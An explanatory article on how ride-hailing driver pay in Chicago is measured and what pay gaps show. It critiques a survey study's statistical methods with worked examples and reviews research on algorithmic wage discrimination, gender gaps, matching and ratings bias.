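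The 1.2 percent figure does not cover everything the platforms mean. Crowe had no data from delivery apps, and 17 percent of respondents to the city's 2021 survey said they delivered restaurant food during the pandemic, up from 8 percent before it. Crowe also could not tell whether someone logged in to a single app was ready to drive. Some driver records lacked the identifiers needed to match them across companies.

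Waiting that ends in a declined offer is harder to classify. HR&Advisors' *Uber Rideshare Driver Earnings and Benchmarking Study* (2025), which Uber commissioned, counts waiting only if it comes immediately before an accepted trip. This excludes time a driver spends at home with the app on, but also the 20 minutes a driver waits at the curb before turning down a bad offer. In Parrott and Reich's survey of Minnesota drivers, 83 percent said they rejected trips because the pay was too low or the destination would make another trip hard to find. If the waiting before those rejections doesn't count, a platform that made worse offers could appear to pay better by the hour, because drivers would decline more of them and more of their waiting would go uncounted.

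HR&A Advisors describe their method as standard practice and cite Parrott and Reich's Minnesota study as a precedent. But Parrott and Reich complained about how Uber and Lyft had measured waiting time in the data they supplied. The companies had restarted the clock after every declined offer and left out waiting at the end of a shift. Parrott and Reich tested an adjustment for very short waits and found it made little difference to their averages, so they used the companies' figures.

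Researchers had a similar argument over Seattle drivers' pay in 2020. Louis Hyman and colleagues at Cornell, using data and funding from the companies, estimated that drivers earned $23.27 an hour. Parrott and Reich surveyed drivers and estimated about $9.70. Fox Business' *Most Uber, Lyft drivers in Seattle not poorly paid* reported that Parrott and Reich objected to the Cornell team counting tips and leaving out some waiting time, and that Hyman disputed their calculations. Parrott and Reich later attributed the gap mainly to waiting that led to no trip and to the Cornell team's low cost figure of 19 cents a mile. They wrote that the two estimates largely agreed under similar assumptions.

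Deducting vehicle costs can change hourly pay as much as counting waiting time. For Chicago in 2024, HR&A Advisors estimated average pay at $29.35 an hour including tips, or $23.01 after deducting 33 cents a mile. The drivers averaged about 19 miles an hour, so deducting that year's IRS mileage rate of 67 cents would leave roughly $16.50, close to Chicago's minimum wage of $16.20.

Most of the disagreement over costs is about whether drivers would own a car anyway. HR&A Advisors assume that most would, so they leave out the cost of financing the car and the value it loses with age. Parrott and Reich estimated costs in Minnesota at 63.8 cents a mile, including 28.7 cents for acquiring the vehicle. HR&A's approach suits someone who drives the family car a few evenings a week, while Parrott and Reich's is more realistic for someone who bought a car to drive for Uber.

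An auditor who compares groups of drivers only by their pay per trip hour can miss a disparity. Suppose two groups both earn $40 per trip hour, but one has passengers for 60 percent of its session time and the other for 50 percent. The first earns $24 per session hour and the second $20. The difference might come from how the platform assigns trips or from where and when the drivers choose to work.

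## Testing driver pay by race, insurance and tenure

Liu and colleagues compared the hourly pay that taxi, ride-hailing and livery drivers reported in the city's 2021 survey. They grouped drivers by age, race or ethnicity, education, health insurance, time on the job and hours worked, and had a reason to suspect that each might affect pay. For example, platforms might favor older drivers as safer, and passengers might cancel on drivers of some races or give them lower ratings.

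They tested each of the six characteristics with a chi-square test, which checks whether groups are spread differently across categories, in this case bands of hourly pay. Four showed a statistically significant difference.

| Characteristic | Usable answers | Significant? | Reported pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnicity | nearly 3,000 | yes | Asian drivers lowest: median and mode both $12–13 |
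| Health insurance | at most 1,600 | yes | Medicaid and Medicare holders lowest: median $12–13, mode under $10 |
| Time on the job | nearly 3,000 | yes | under 1 year and over 10 years lowest: median $12–13, mode under $10 |
| Weekly hours | nearly 3,000 | yes | hourly pay rises with hours |
| Age | nearly 3,000 | no | none |
| Education | at most 1,600 | no | none |

The median here is the band that contains the group's middle driver, and the mode is the band with the most drivers. For insurance, the figures of $12–13 and under $10 are probably the median and mode of a single group, because "Medicaid or Medicare" is one answer in the City of Chicago's summary of the survey. The wording could also mean that Medicaid holders were at $12–13 and Medicare holders under $10.

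Chicago's minimum wage was $14 an hour at the time, according to the Illinois Economic Policy Institute, so the typical driver in each of these groups reported earning less than the legal minimum for employees. That minimum does not apply to most drivers, because they are independent contractors. The study's text gives no medians for the better-paid groups, so it is unclear how much less these drivers earned than others.

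Liu and colleagues then entered all six characteristics into a linear regression. Race had the strongest effect on hourly pay. Insurance, time on the job and weekly hours had slightly smaller effects, all similar in size. Long-serving drivers did not earn more, although the researchers had expected them to, as in other industries. Driving longer did raise hourly pay, which the researchers had not expected because platforms use game-like bonuses to keep people on the road.

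The study's abstract describes pay as "significantly influenced" by these factors, although the tests can show only that pay varies with them. The discussion is worded more carefully, describing the link between race and pay as a strong association and stating that public data were not enough to separate discrimination from other explanations.

### How the chi-square test works

In an invented survey of 1,200 drivers, 1,000 are in group A and 200 are in group B. In group A, 300 drivers (30 percent) are in the lowest pay band, compared with 90 drivers (45 percent) in group B.

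The null hypothesis is that pay band is independent of group. Across both groups, 390 of the 1,200 drivers, or 32.5 percent, are in the lowest band. If that percentage held in each group, the lowest band would contain 325 drivers from group A and 65 from group B. The table gives these expected counts in parentheses.

| | Lowest band | Higher bands | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 300 (325) | 700 (675) | 1,000 |
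| Group B | 90 (65) | 110 (135) | 200 |
| Total | 390 | 810 | 1,200 |

For each of the four cells, the researcher squares the difference between the actual and expected counts and divides by the expected count. The sum is the chi-square statistic:

χ² = 25²/325 + 25²/675 + 25²/65 + 25²/135 ≈ 1.92 + 0.93 + 9.62 + 4.63 = 17.1

In a table with two rows and two columns, a chi-square above 3.84 gives a p-value below 0.05. A chi-square of 17.1 gives a p-value of about 0.00004, so chance differences in who answered are a very poor explanation for the gap.

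Chi-square grows with the number of drivers as well as with the size of the gap. A survey ten times as large with the same percentages would have a chi-square of 171. Cramér's V removes the effect of sample size. It is the square root of χ² / (n × (k − 1)), where n is the number of drivers and k is the smaller of the number of rows and the number of columns. It runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. Here it is √(17.1 / 1,200), or 0.12.

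Calling 0.12 a weak association, as is conventional, can also be misleading, because drivers in group B are one and a half times as likely to be in the lowest band. The result is clearest when reported as a gap of 15 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 7.5 to 22.5 points.

Liu and colleagues report neither Cramér's V nor the size of any gap, so their significant results could reflect anything from minor to severe gaps. With 3,000 answers split evenly between two groups, a difference only slightly larger than 33 percent versus 30 percent in the lowest band would be statistically significant.

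The charts for race and insurance don't easily supply the missing information either. According to the captions, they show each group's share of the drivers in each pay band, which depends heavily on the group's size. In the invented survey, 77 percent of the lowest-paid drivers belong to group A, even though group B's drivers are more likely to be low-paid.

### Pay bands have an order

An ordinary chi-square test treats pay bands as unrelated labels, like colors. Shuffling the columns so that "under $10" sits between two higher bands would leave the result unchanged. This wastes information when one group is consistently a little lower paid. For example, suppose two groups of 100 drivers fall into five bands as follows:

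| | Band 1 (lowest) | Band 2 | Band 3 | Band 4 | Band 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group C | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Group D | 28 | 24 | 20 | 16 | 12 |

Group D leans toward the lower bands, but chi-square is only 4.1, which gives a p-value of 0.39 for a table of this size. A trend test, which numbers the bands from 1 to 5 and compares the groups' averages, gives a p-value of about 0.04.

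An ordinary chi-square test ignores the order of the categories, so it could miss a gradual rise or fall in pay with age or education. This casts more doubt on the two results that were not significant than on the four that were. Education also had about half as many usable answers as most of the other characteristics. If 1,600 drivers were split evenly among four levels of education, the confidence interval for the gap between any two levels would extend more than 6 points either way. Liu and colleagues accurately report no significant evidence of age discrimination, but their result does not show that drivers of all ages earn the same.

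### Many tests at once

Running more tests makes false positives more likely. If none of the six characteristics were related to pay and the tests were independent, the probability of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26 percent. The probability of four false positives out of six would be less than 1 in 10,000, so chance alone doesn't explain the study's overall pattern.

Chance could explain some of the differences in the finer comparisons. Liu and colleagues also ran chi-square tests on pairs of groups, and five racial groups make ten pairs. With a threshold of 0.05 for each pair, there would be nearly a 30 percent chance of at least one false positive even if all five groups had the same pay. A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which would lower it to 0.005 here. The study mentions no correction and gives no p-values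 for pay, so readers cannot apply one themselves.

### When a third factor explains the gap

A very low p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation but does not rule out any other explanation. Suppose the researcher with the invented survey splits the drivers by working hours. In both groups, 25 percent of full-time drivers and 50 percent of part-time drivers are in the lowest band.

| | Group A: drivers | Group A: lowest band | Group B: drivers | Group B: lowest band |
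|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time | 800 | 200 (25%) | 40 | 10 (25%) |
| Part-time | 200 | 100 (50%) | 160 | 80 (50%) |
| All | 1,000 | 300 (30%) | 200 | 90 (45%) |

The gap disappears when full-timers and part-timers are looked at separately. Within each category, drivers in groups A and B are equally likely to be low-paid. Group B looked worse off only because 80 percent of its drivers work part-time, compared with 20 percent of group A's. Working hours are a confounder, a factor related to both group and pay that creates an association between them.

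The 17.1 figure reflects a real pay disparity, since Group B's drivers are more likely to be low-paid. Splitting the drivers by hours shows that those with similar hours have similar pay.

In Chicago, a survey could easily make a group of ride-hailing drivers look worse paid because more of them work part-time, even if platforms treated all drivers alike. In the company records that Crowe analyzed, part-time drivers were more than twice as likely as full-timers to earn $20 or less per hour of session time, so groups with more part-timers would tend to show lower pay.

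But splitting by hours can also hide a real problem. Perhaps group B's drivers went part-time because the platform sent them fewer trips and a full week was no longer worth working. Their short hours would then be part of how the disparity arose, and comparing only drivers with equal hours would leave that out. The table would look the same whether or not this happened, so the researcher has to know something about why drivers work the hours they do.

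### The result for race

Liu and colleagues included hours in their regression, so shorter working weeks among Asian drivers do not fully explain the race result, provided the regression captured the effect of hours correctly. The study does not describe any adjustment for the kind of vehicle a person drove, which is probably the more serious problem because the survey pooled taxi, livery and ride-hailing drivers.

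If Asian drivers in the survey were more likely than others to drive taxis, the race gap could be partly a gap between taxi drivers and other drivers. The invented table also illustrates this if "taxi" replaces "part-time." Taxi work had nearly collapsed by the time of the survey, and no platform set the fare on an ordinary metered trip, so low wages among taxi drivers would not be evidence about how Uber or Lyft pays. The survey file records each driver's type, so this would be easy to check.

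The regression's ranking is also hard to interpret. The study reports that race had the strongest effect but does not give the coefficients or their confidence intervals. Coefficients for different characteristics are in different units, so a larger coefficient does not necessarily mean a larger effect on pay. Suppose drivers in one group earn $1 an hour less than others, while each extra hour worked per week is associated with 10 cents more in hourly pay. The group coefficient is ten times as large, but the pay difference between a 10-hour week and a 40-hour week is $3 an hour.

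Race is a category, so an analyst normally gives each racial group its own indicator variable, which produces several coefficients instead of one. Numbering the groups from 1 to 6 and entering the number would produce a single coefficient, but its value would depend on the order of the groups. The study does not specify which method it used.

A regression on all six characteristics can include only drivers who answered all six questions, unless the analyst fills in the missing answers. Since insurance and education had at most 1,600 answers each, the regression probably included about half as many drivers as the test on race alone.

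The study's text omits another important number, how many of those drivers were Asian. A separate survey, *Quality of the Gig* (Petrucci, Manzo and Bruno, 2023), covered 502 drivers for passenger and delivery apps in the Chicago area between November 2021 and March 2022. According to an earlier presentation of the survey under the same title (Petrucci, Manzo and Bruno, 2022), 4.6 percent of the sample, or about 23 people, was Asian or Pacific Islander. If half of them were low-paid, the confidence interval would run from about 30 to 70 percent. The same proportion of the city's 3,000 usable answers would be about 140 drivers, and the interval would run from roughly 42 to 58 percent, which is enough to detect a large gap but not to measure one precisely.

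Race could plausibly affect pay through passengers' ratings and cancellations. Liu and colleagues suggest that racial bias in ratings could affect earnings even if the pricing algorithm never uses race. Petrucci and colleagues found that drivers of color were more likely to report a passenger canceling after the driver had arrived at the pickup. A driver who loses trips this way spends more of the session unpaid. Neither survey measured how much biased ratings or late cancellations reduce pay, and both problems would need to affect Asian drivers more than other drivers of color to account for the 2024 result.

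### Nobody could have driven for a platform for ten years

The result for time on the job has a basic problem, because no one could truthfully have reported more than ten years on a ride-hailing platform in Chicago. The companies entered that market in 2014, according to the City of Chicago, about seven years before the survey.

The city's summary shows how long respondents of each driver type had worked as chauffeurs, the city's term for professional drivers of all three kinds. Each figure marked "about" is 100 minus the other percentages.

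| Time as a chauffeur | All respondents | Ride-hailing only | Taxi only | Livery only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 8% | 3–4% | 3–4% | 3–4% |
| 1–4 years | 52% | 62% | about 24% | about 10% |
| 5–9 years | 25% | 30% | 23% | 19% |
| 10 years or more | 14% | about 4% | 49% | 67% |

Roughly half of the taxi drivers and two-thirds of the livery drivers had at least ten years' experience, compared with about one in 25 ride-hailing drivers. Crowe warned in a footnote that ride-hailing drivers may have misjudged their time on the job. Some may also have counted years they spent driving a taxi before joining a platform.

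By a rough calculation, if every respondent had been either a taxi driver or a ride-hailing driver, taxi drivers would need to make up about 22 percent of the total to bring the share of drivers with ten years or more to 14 percent. They would then account for more than three-quarters of that long-serving group. The low pay that Liu and colleagues found among the longest-serving drivers therefore probably reflects, in large part, what taxi drivers earned during the pandemic.

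No analysis of this survey can separate the effect of being a new driver from the effect of having worked only during the pandemic. Anyone with less than a year's experience in March 2021 had started after the pandemic reached Chicago. Unlike these newcomers, drivers who had been working since 2018 could remember better earnings from before the pandemic when they reported their averages.

Drivers leaving the job would also produce part of the pattern. Suppose half of new drivers can make $20 an hour and the other half only $10, perhaps because they live far from the demand. If the lower-earning half quit within a year, average pay is $15 among new drivers and $20 among those who remain, although nobody's pay has changed. By Slee's count, more than half of Chicago's ride-hailing drivers are no longer active a year later, so turnover is high enough for this to matter.

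Liu and colleagues interpret their result as showing "a degree of algorithmic favoritism" toward fairly new drivers who already have some experience. They connect it with drivers' complaints that platforms favor newcomers. The survey doesn't support that conclusion, since drivers with one to nine years' experience may have reported higher pay simply because most of them drove for platforms, while most of the longest-serving drivers did not.

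### Insurance may be a result of low pay

The City of Chicago's summary gives the following answers on health insurance:

| Source of health insurance | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Medicaid or Medicare | 30% |
| None | 26% |
| Another employer | 18% |
| Bought it themselves | 12% |
| A family member | 12% |
| The company they drove for | 2% |

Medicaid is public health insurance for people with low incomes. In 2021, a single adult in Illinois could generally qualify with an income of up to about $17,800 a year. A driver working all year could stay under that limit with 27 hours a week at a net $12.50 an hour, or 17 hours a week at $20. Because eligibility depends on having a low income, drivers with Medicaid would have lower pay and shorter hours than other drivers even if insurance had no effect on earnings.

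Medicare mainly covers people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. Drivers on Medicare may avoid late nights or long shifts, or drive only to supplement a pension. Because the survey apparently combined Medicare and Medicaid in one answer, researchers can't tell how much of the low pay comes from each group. They could make a reasonable guess from respondents' ages, since most of those under 65 would have Medicaid.

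Drivers without insurance were not the lowest-paid group, which fits this explanation because someone who earns slightly too much for Medicaid may still be unable to afford a private plan. This result would be harder to explain if lacking good insurance caused platforms to pay drivers less. Platforms also have no obvious reason to know how their drivers are insured.

Insurance may also indicate whether a driver has another job. The 18 percent with coverage from another employer can drive only when fares are high, while drivers with no other income have less choice about when to work. The pay gap by insurance status could therefore reflect differences in the time of day people drive.

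If drivers' pay affects which insurance they have, adjusting for insurance can distort the regression's other estimates. Suppose 60 percent of one racial group and 30 percent of another earn $12 an hour, and everyone else earns $20. All the $12 drivers have Medicaid and none of the others do. Average pay is $15.20 in the first group and $17.60 in the second. But drivers with the same insurance status all earn the same amount, so a regression that adjusted for insurance would estimate the effect of race as zero, despite the gap of $2.40 an hour between the two groups.

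The numbers follow the same pattern as when the invented survey was split by working hours. That split exposed a misleading comparison, but splitting by insurance would hide a real difference, because insurance depends on pay, whereas working hours help determine it. An analyst should therefore leave insurance out when estimating the race gap. In practice, pay and Medicaid are less closely linked than in this example, so the distortion in the 2024 study would be smaller, though it may have made the race effect look weaker than it was.

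### The result for working hours

The finding that hourly pay rises with weekly hours is the easiest to believe, since it agrees with the company records on full-time and part-time drivers.

The cause is less certain. Drivers may learn where and when to work as they put in more hours, or earn bonuses for completing a set number of trips. People who find they can earn $25 an hour may also choose to drive more than people who earn $12. Some of the pattern in the company records comes from Crowe's definition of full-time, which is based on hours with passengers. A driver who waits a long time between trips earns less per session hour and is also less likely to reach 30 hours with passengers.

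Liu and colleagues describe the characteristic as average driving time per day in their methods but as weekly working hours in their results. Someone who drives only on Saturdays, for ten hours, works a long day but few hours a week, so the choice of measure could affect who counts as a heavy user of the app.

### Who answered, and what they reported

In its survey, the city asked many questions separately about 2019 and about the pandemic months of April to December 2020. Of the 6,447 people who answered whether they had driven in 2019, 5,677 said yes. Only 4,459 answered the same question about the pandemic, and 2,562 of them said yes. Liu and colleagues do not say which period their pay figures cover, though the period affects every result. If the figures cover the pandemic, they leave out everyone who had stopped driving, and any group whose low earners stopped sooner would look better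 paid than it was.

Market conditions were also changing during the survey. Dang and colleagues found that what passengers paid per hour of driving rose steeply from early 2021 and peaked around August. In March 2021, a driver who thought about the previous week might give a quite different answer from one who averaged over the previous year.

The falling number of answers suggests that many people gave up partway through, although some may have skipped questions that did not apply to them. If those who stopped were paid differently from those who finished, their absence could greatly distort a comparison. In the invented survey, suppose another 100 drivers from group B had left the pay question blank, and only 20 of them were in the lowest band. The true share of group B in that band would be 110 out of 300, or 37 percent, and the gap with group A would shrink from 15 percentage points to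 7.

People also chose whether to take part. The City of Chicago emailed the anonymous survey to drivers, posted the link publicly and asked companies, driver advocacy groups and all 50 ward offices to promote it. Drivers knew that the city was studying their industry, so those who were unhappy with their pay had more reason to respond, and some may have understated what they earned. If everyone understated their pay, all the averages would be lower, but the gaps between groups would stay roughly the same. If one advocacy group was especially good at getting its members to respond, the gaps would change too.

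Survey results can depend on who is sampled. In the city's survey, 56 percent of respondents had public insurance or none. Petrucci and colleagues put the figure at 40 percent, even though they also counted private plans with government subsidies. They found that 62 percent of drivers worked more than 30 hours a week, whereas only about 20 percent of ride-hailing drivers in Crowe's company records were logged in for that long. Part of the difference in hours is because survey respondents add up their time on several apps, including delivery apps. But surveys probably also attract people who drive a lot.

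Finally, respondents had to decide for themselves what counted as hourly pay. The City of Chicago describes the question as one about estimated take-home earnings, which suggests pay after costs. Some drivers would have deducted fuel, others fuel and car payments, and others nothing. They may also have disagreed about whether waiting counts as work. The driver in the previous section could honestly have answered anything from $12 to $40. If taxi drivers tend to count the whole shift and ride-hailing drivers only the time with a passenger, a gap would appear between the two groups even if their pay were the same.

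### A stronger analysis of the same survey

Much of this could be fixed without collecting new data. The most important step would be to limit the analysis to people who drove only for ride-hailing platforms. This would remove nearly all drivers with ten or more years of experience, and the few who remained could go into a separate category for doubtful answers.

The analyst would need to avoid excluding new drivers. Among all respondents, 8 percent had less than a year's experience, compared with 3 to 4 percent in each single-type group. Many of the newest drivers must therefore have combined several types of work or not been assigned a type. A filter based only on what people drove in 2019 would remove drivers who started later.

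An ordered model would make better use of the pay bands. The most common kind estimates the odds that a driver falls in a given band or a lower one:

log (odds of band k or lower) = cₖ + b × group B + d × part-time

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. In the invented survey, the odds of being in the lowest band are 300/700 for group A and 90/110 for group B. In a model that included only the group, group B's odds would be 1.9 times group A's. Once part-time work is included, that ratio falls to exactly 1, and the odds for part-timers are 3 times those for full-timers.

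This model assumes that a characteristic shifts drivers in the same direction all along the pay scale, which may not be true of working hours. In Crowe's records, part-time drivers were more common than full-time drivers both at $10 an hour or less and above $50. Interval regression is an alternative that treats each answer as an unknown amount within its pay band and estimates gaps in dollars. It could also allow part-timers' pay to vary more than full-timers'.

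The analyst should also adjust for other factors in the survey, such as when drivers preferred to work and whether they owned, leased or rented their vehicle. Comparing drivers with similar schedules would help separate the effects of race or insurance from the higher pay at certain times of day. The analyst should report each gap before and after these adjustments, since some of these factors may be part of how a disparity arises, and should leave insurance out when estimating the other gaps.

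Each estimate should have a confidence interval corrected for the number of comparisons. If a racial group had 150 drivers out of 3,000 and about 30 percent of drivers were low-paid, the uncorrected interval for the gap in low pay between that group and everyone else would extend about 7.5 percentage points either way. The interval would be wider if the analysis were restricted to ride-hailing drivers.

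The analyst could also check which kinds of drivers most often skipped the pay and insurance questions, and give more weight to the answers from similar drivers who did respond. Weighting could also match the share of full-time drivers to company records. But it corrects only for characteristics that the survey recorded. It would not help if, among drivers of the same race with the same hours and experience, those with the lowest pay were the most likely to respond.

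## When a pay gap is evidence of discrimination

Even a flawless analysis of Chicago's survey would show only a pay gap between groups of drivers. Calling that gap discrimination can mean several things, and each requires different evidence.

### Four different claims

A pay disparity is any difference in pay between groups, whether it comes from racism, rush-hour driving or luck. The Chicago results for race and time on the job are disparities in this sense.

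Unequal treatment by group means that a driver would have earned more as a member of another group, with everything else the same. For example, a platform would treat drivers unequally if it used race in its pay formula and offered Asian drivers $13 for trips that paid everyone else $14.

A neutral rule with unequal effects applies the same terms to everyone but leaves one group worse off. Suppose a platform pays a bonus for driving between midnight and 3 a.m., and women take those shifts less often because they feel unsafe. Women will earn less, although the bonus is open to all. Whether that is unfair depends on how good the platform's reasons for the bonus are and whether another rule would work equally well.

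"Algorithmic wage discrimination" is a newer idea that concerns individuals rather than groups. The law professor Dubal (2023), in *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*, uses the term for a practice in which individuals earn different hourly pay for broadly similar work because a firm calculates pay with changing formulas and detailed data, which may cover location, supply and demand, or the worker's own behavior. It resembles price discrimination, in which a seller charges each customer as much as that person will pay, except that the firm may pay each worker as little as that person will accept.

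Two brothers who both drove for Uber opened their apps in the same room and saw nearly identical jobs, but one brother's offers were slightly higher, according to the public radio station WFDD (2023). The gap can't be due to race, and the brothers were the same distance from the passenger. San Francisco Public Press' *Drivers Protest Uber's Black Box Fare System* describes drivers who put their phones on one table and saw different pay for the same ride, on Lyft as well as Uber.

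Dubal's definition, read literally, also covers surge pay, which rises for every driver in an area. The more serious and more disputed claim is that platforms set each driver's pay using data about that driver, such as which offers they have turned down. If they do, this could create pay gaps between groups, because drivers with few other ways to earn a living would accept worse offers, and some groups have fewer alternatives than others.

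### The argument from a pay gap to discrimination

The usual argument runs as follows:

1. Drivers in one group earn less than drivers in another for the same work.
2. An algorithm sets their pay.
3. Legitimate factors, such as hours and experience, do not explain the gap.
4. Therefore the algorithm discriminates against the lower-paid group.

Whether one group earns less can depend on which hours the researcher counts and on who answered the survey.

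The platform's software sets the pay for each trip, but a driver's hourly earnings also depend on how many trips the driver gets, which passengers cancel or tip, and which offers the driver takes. Platforms also run separate systems for matching drivers with passengers and for bonuses. Dubal's *The House Always Wins* describes a driver named Domingo who was one trip short of a $100 bonus for 96 rides. In some weeks Uber offered his friends a bonus but not him. Because of bonuses like these, two drivers could earn different amounts even if they were paid the same for every trip.

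The claim that legitimate factors do not explain the gap is the hardest to establish, because a researcher can adjust only for factors in the data. If group B's drivers have older cars that don't qualify for the platform's premium service, and nobody asked about cars, the older cars could explain the entire remaining gap.

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would be too specific. A pay formula that ignores race could produce the gap by relying on something else that differs between the groups. It would then be a neutral rule with unequal effects. To show unequal treatment, an auditor would have to find either that pay changes when only the driver's group changes, or that the algorithm's inputs include the group or a close stand-in for it. Outside auditors of driver pay can rarely do either.

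### How adjusting for ratings or area can hide discrimination

Adjustment can also hide real discrimination. Suppose passengers give group B's drivers lower ratings for the same service, and the platform sends its best trips to drivers rated 4.9 or higher, who earn $24 an hour while the rest earn $18.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers rated 4.9 or higher | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Their hourly pay | $24.00 | $24.00 |
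| Hourly pay of the other drivers | $18.00 | $18.00 |
| Average hourly pay | $22.80 | $21.00 |

Group B earns $1.80 an hour less on average, but a researcher who compares drivers with the same rating will find no gap. That comparison would be fair if the ratings measured service accurately. Here they don't, so adjusting for them hides the discrimination that the researcher is looking for. The pay data would look the same whether or not the ratings were accurate, so the researcher needs evidence about the ratings themselves, such as whether group B's drivers get fewer stars for trips that were just as prompt and smooth.

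Adjusting for area raises a similar difficulty. If a platform pays all drivers in a neighborhood the same rate per mile, but sets lower rates where most of group B's drivers live and work, adjusting for area closes the gap. A researcher should adjust for area when asking whether a platform pays two drivers differently for the same trip, but not when asking whether its local rates put a group at a disadvantage, because the adjustment would remove the pay difference being studied. Adjusting for hours causes the same problem if drivers work short weeks because they can't get enough trips.

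### The gender gap among Uber drivers

In *The Gender Earnings Gap in the Gig Economy*, Cook, Diamond and colleagues (2021) used Uber's own records, which outside auditors lack, of more than a million American drivers from January 2015 to March 2017. They found that men earned about 7 percent more an hour than women. Because one co-author, Jonathan Hall, was an Uber economist, the team could report that neither the pay formula nor the system for assigning trips used a driver's gender.

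If that is right, the formula did not treat women differently, and something else must have produced the gap. Cook and colleagues attributed all of it to men driving faster, having more experience on the platform and working in better-paying places. They found no sign that drivers' choice of hours or discrimination by passengers contributed.

They reached this result with a decomposition, which divides a gap among the factors behind it. A regression first estimates how much hourly pay goes with each factor when the others stay the same. The researcher then multiplies that amount by the difference between the groups' averages:

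contribution = (men's average − women's average) × pay per unit of the factor

Suppose men average $21.40 an hour and women $20.00, a gap of 7 percent.

| Factor | Difference between men and women | Pay that goes with it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.5 mph faster | $1.30 per mph | $0.65 |
| Experience | 350 more trips | $1.40 per 1,000 trips | $0.49 |
| Location | 13 percentage points more time in high-paying areas | $2.00 an hour more in those areas | $0.26 |
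| Total | | | $1.40 |

The three factors explain the whole gap. The regression has to include them together because experienced drivers may also know the best areas. A researcher who added experience first and location afterwards would attribute the effects of both to experience.

The invented figures roughly match the real split. In a 2018 working-paper version of the study, Cook and colleagues attributed nearly half of the gap to speed, over a third to experience and about a fifth to location. They traced the difference in location mainly to where drivers lived and, to a lesser extent, to safety concerns.

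A decomposition identifies the factors that produce a pay gap, but not whether it is fair for each factor to affect pay. For example, if a platform pays drivers 90 cents a mile and 20 cents a minute, a 6-mile trip that lasts 20 minutes pays $9.40, or $28.20 per trip hour. A faster driver who finishes in 18 minutes gets $9.00, or $30.00 per trip hour. If the platform paid 47 cents a minute and nothing per mile, both would earn $28.20 per trip hour, so speed raises hourly pay only because the company chose to pay by the mile.

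Dubal objects more broadly that the study presents the effects of Uber's pay system as drivers' free choices. The speed example partly supports this. Dubal's claim that the gap results from algorithmic wage discrimination is harder to accept. A rate card with the same per-mile rate for everyone does not base pay on individual data, so the 7 percent gap is better evidence of a neutral rule with unequal effects.

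The finding also describes rate-card pay, which Uber has since replaced in many cities, and outsiders don't know how much the current formula rewards speed. The results don't carry over to race either, because passengers who treat male and female drivers alike may still treat drivers of different races differently.

### Unequal pay from matching alone

Matching drivers with passengers can produce unequal incomes even among identical drivers. In *Ride-share matching algorithms generate income inequality*, Bokányi and Hannák (2019) simulated a city in which cars moved along a square grid and each request went to the nearest free car. They used New York taxi data to choose realistic numbers of cars and passengers. All drivers were equally capable and worked the equivalent of a 40-hour week.

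The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone earns the same and approaches 1 when one person earns everything. It equals half the average difference in income between two randomly chosen drivers, divided by average income. If average income were $600 a week, two randomly chosen drivers would differ by $384 on average with a Gini coefficient of 0.32, and by $12 with a coefficient of 0.01.

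When demand was low, the coefficient was 0.18 with 5 cars per square kilometer, 0.32 with 15 and 0.45 with 25. When passengers wanted 60 percent of the distance drivers could cover, it fell to 0.01 at all three densities because nearly every driver was busy.

Geography made a large difference. When most trips began in the center and ended on the outskirts, drivers ended up far from the next request, and the coefficient was still 0.38 at that higher level of demand. When drivers returned to the center after each trip instead of waiting where they were, incomes became more equal and average income rose.

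Bokányi and Hannák also tried a matching rule called "poorest," which assigns trips based on each driver's earnings so far as well as the distance to the passenger. It narrowed the income gaps in every city layout they tested without lowering average income. It raised the average in the city with outward traffic, because it gave more trips to stranded drivers.

These results weaken the case for inferring discrimination from unexplained inequality, because nothing about the drivers explained who did well. Chance is a weaker explanation for gaps between large groups. If incomes follow a bell curve with a Gini coefficient of 0.32, the averages of two groups of 100 drivers could easily differ by 8 percent in a given week. With 10,000 drivers in each group, the typical difference would be under 1 percent. A lasting gap between large groups must have a systematic cause, such as one group living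 farther from areas of high demand.

The simulation leaves out surge pricing and uses a simpler matching rule than a real platform does. The paper accepts that the differences would even out over time in its model. It argues that real platforms may prolong them, because a driver who has a bad start can fall further behind, but it does not simulate that process.

### Passenger ratings and cancellations

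Liu and colleagues suggested that racial bias could affect drivers' pay through passengers' ratings, and drivers have suspected such bias for years. *The Roots of Bias on Uber* (2018), a study of posts on a drivers' forum, quotes a new minority driver who feared that biased ratings would get their account deactivated. Some forum members agreed and others mocked the idea. Because ratings are anonymous, drivers can't find out who is right.

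The best measurements come from BlaBlaCar, a French platform on which people driving between cities sell their spare seats. Passengers see each driver's name, photo and reviews before they book. *Fighting discrimination with reputation* (Lambin and Palikot, 2026) uses listings for trips to and from Paris between 2017 and 2019. Drivers from ethnic minorities who had few or no reviews took in 11.6 percent less than otherwise similar drivers, mostly because they sold fewer seats. After about 20 reviews, the gap was small and no longer statistically significant.

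Reviews seem to have caused the improvement. A rail strike in 2018 sent passengers to BlaBlaCar and gave the drivers who were on the road extra bookings and reviews. Those drivers also earned more after the strike, and the gain was 61 percent larger for minority drivers. Lambin and Palikot estimate that passengers expected minority drivers without reviews to deserve about 3.1 stars out of 5, but these drivers later averaged 4.9.

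Ratings reduced discrimination on BlaBlaCar. They can do less to reduce it on Uber and Lyft, where passengers don't choose from a list of drivers and new drivers therefore don't have to win over doubtful customers. Drivers can still lose their accounts if their ratings are low.

On BlaBlaCar, experienced minority drivers were rated about a tenth of a star lower than other experienced drivers. Lambin and Palikot treat this as a real difference in quality, but from ratings alone we can't tell whether the service was slightly worse or passengers rated minority drivers slightly more harshly.

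If passengers rate minority drivers unfairly, the lower ratings could reduce those drivers' pay. Using American Uber drivers' records, Kala (2026) found in *Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* that drivers rated a tenth of a star higher earned about 53 cents more per trip, after adjusting for the trip's length, place and time. That comes to about $69 a month for a driver who makes 130 trips. The higher ratings may not cause the higher pay, since good drivers may also be better at picking trips, and nobody has shown that American passengers rate minority drivers a tenth of a star too low. The figure does indicate how large the effect of such a bias could be.

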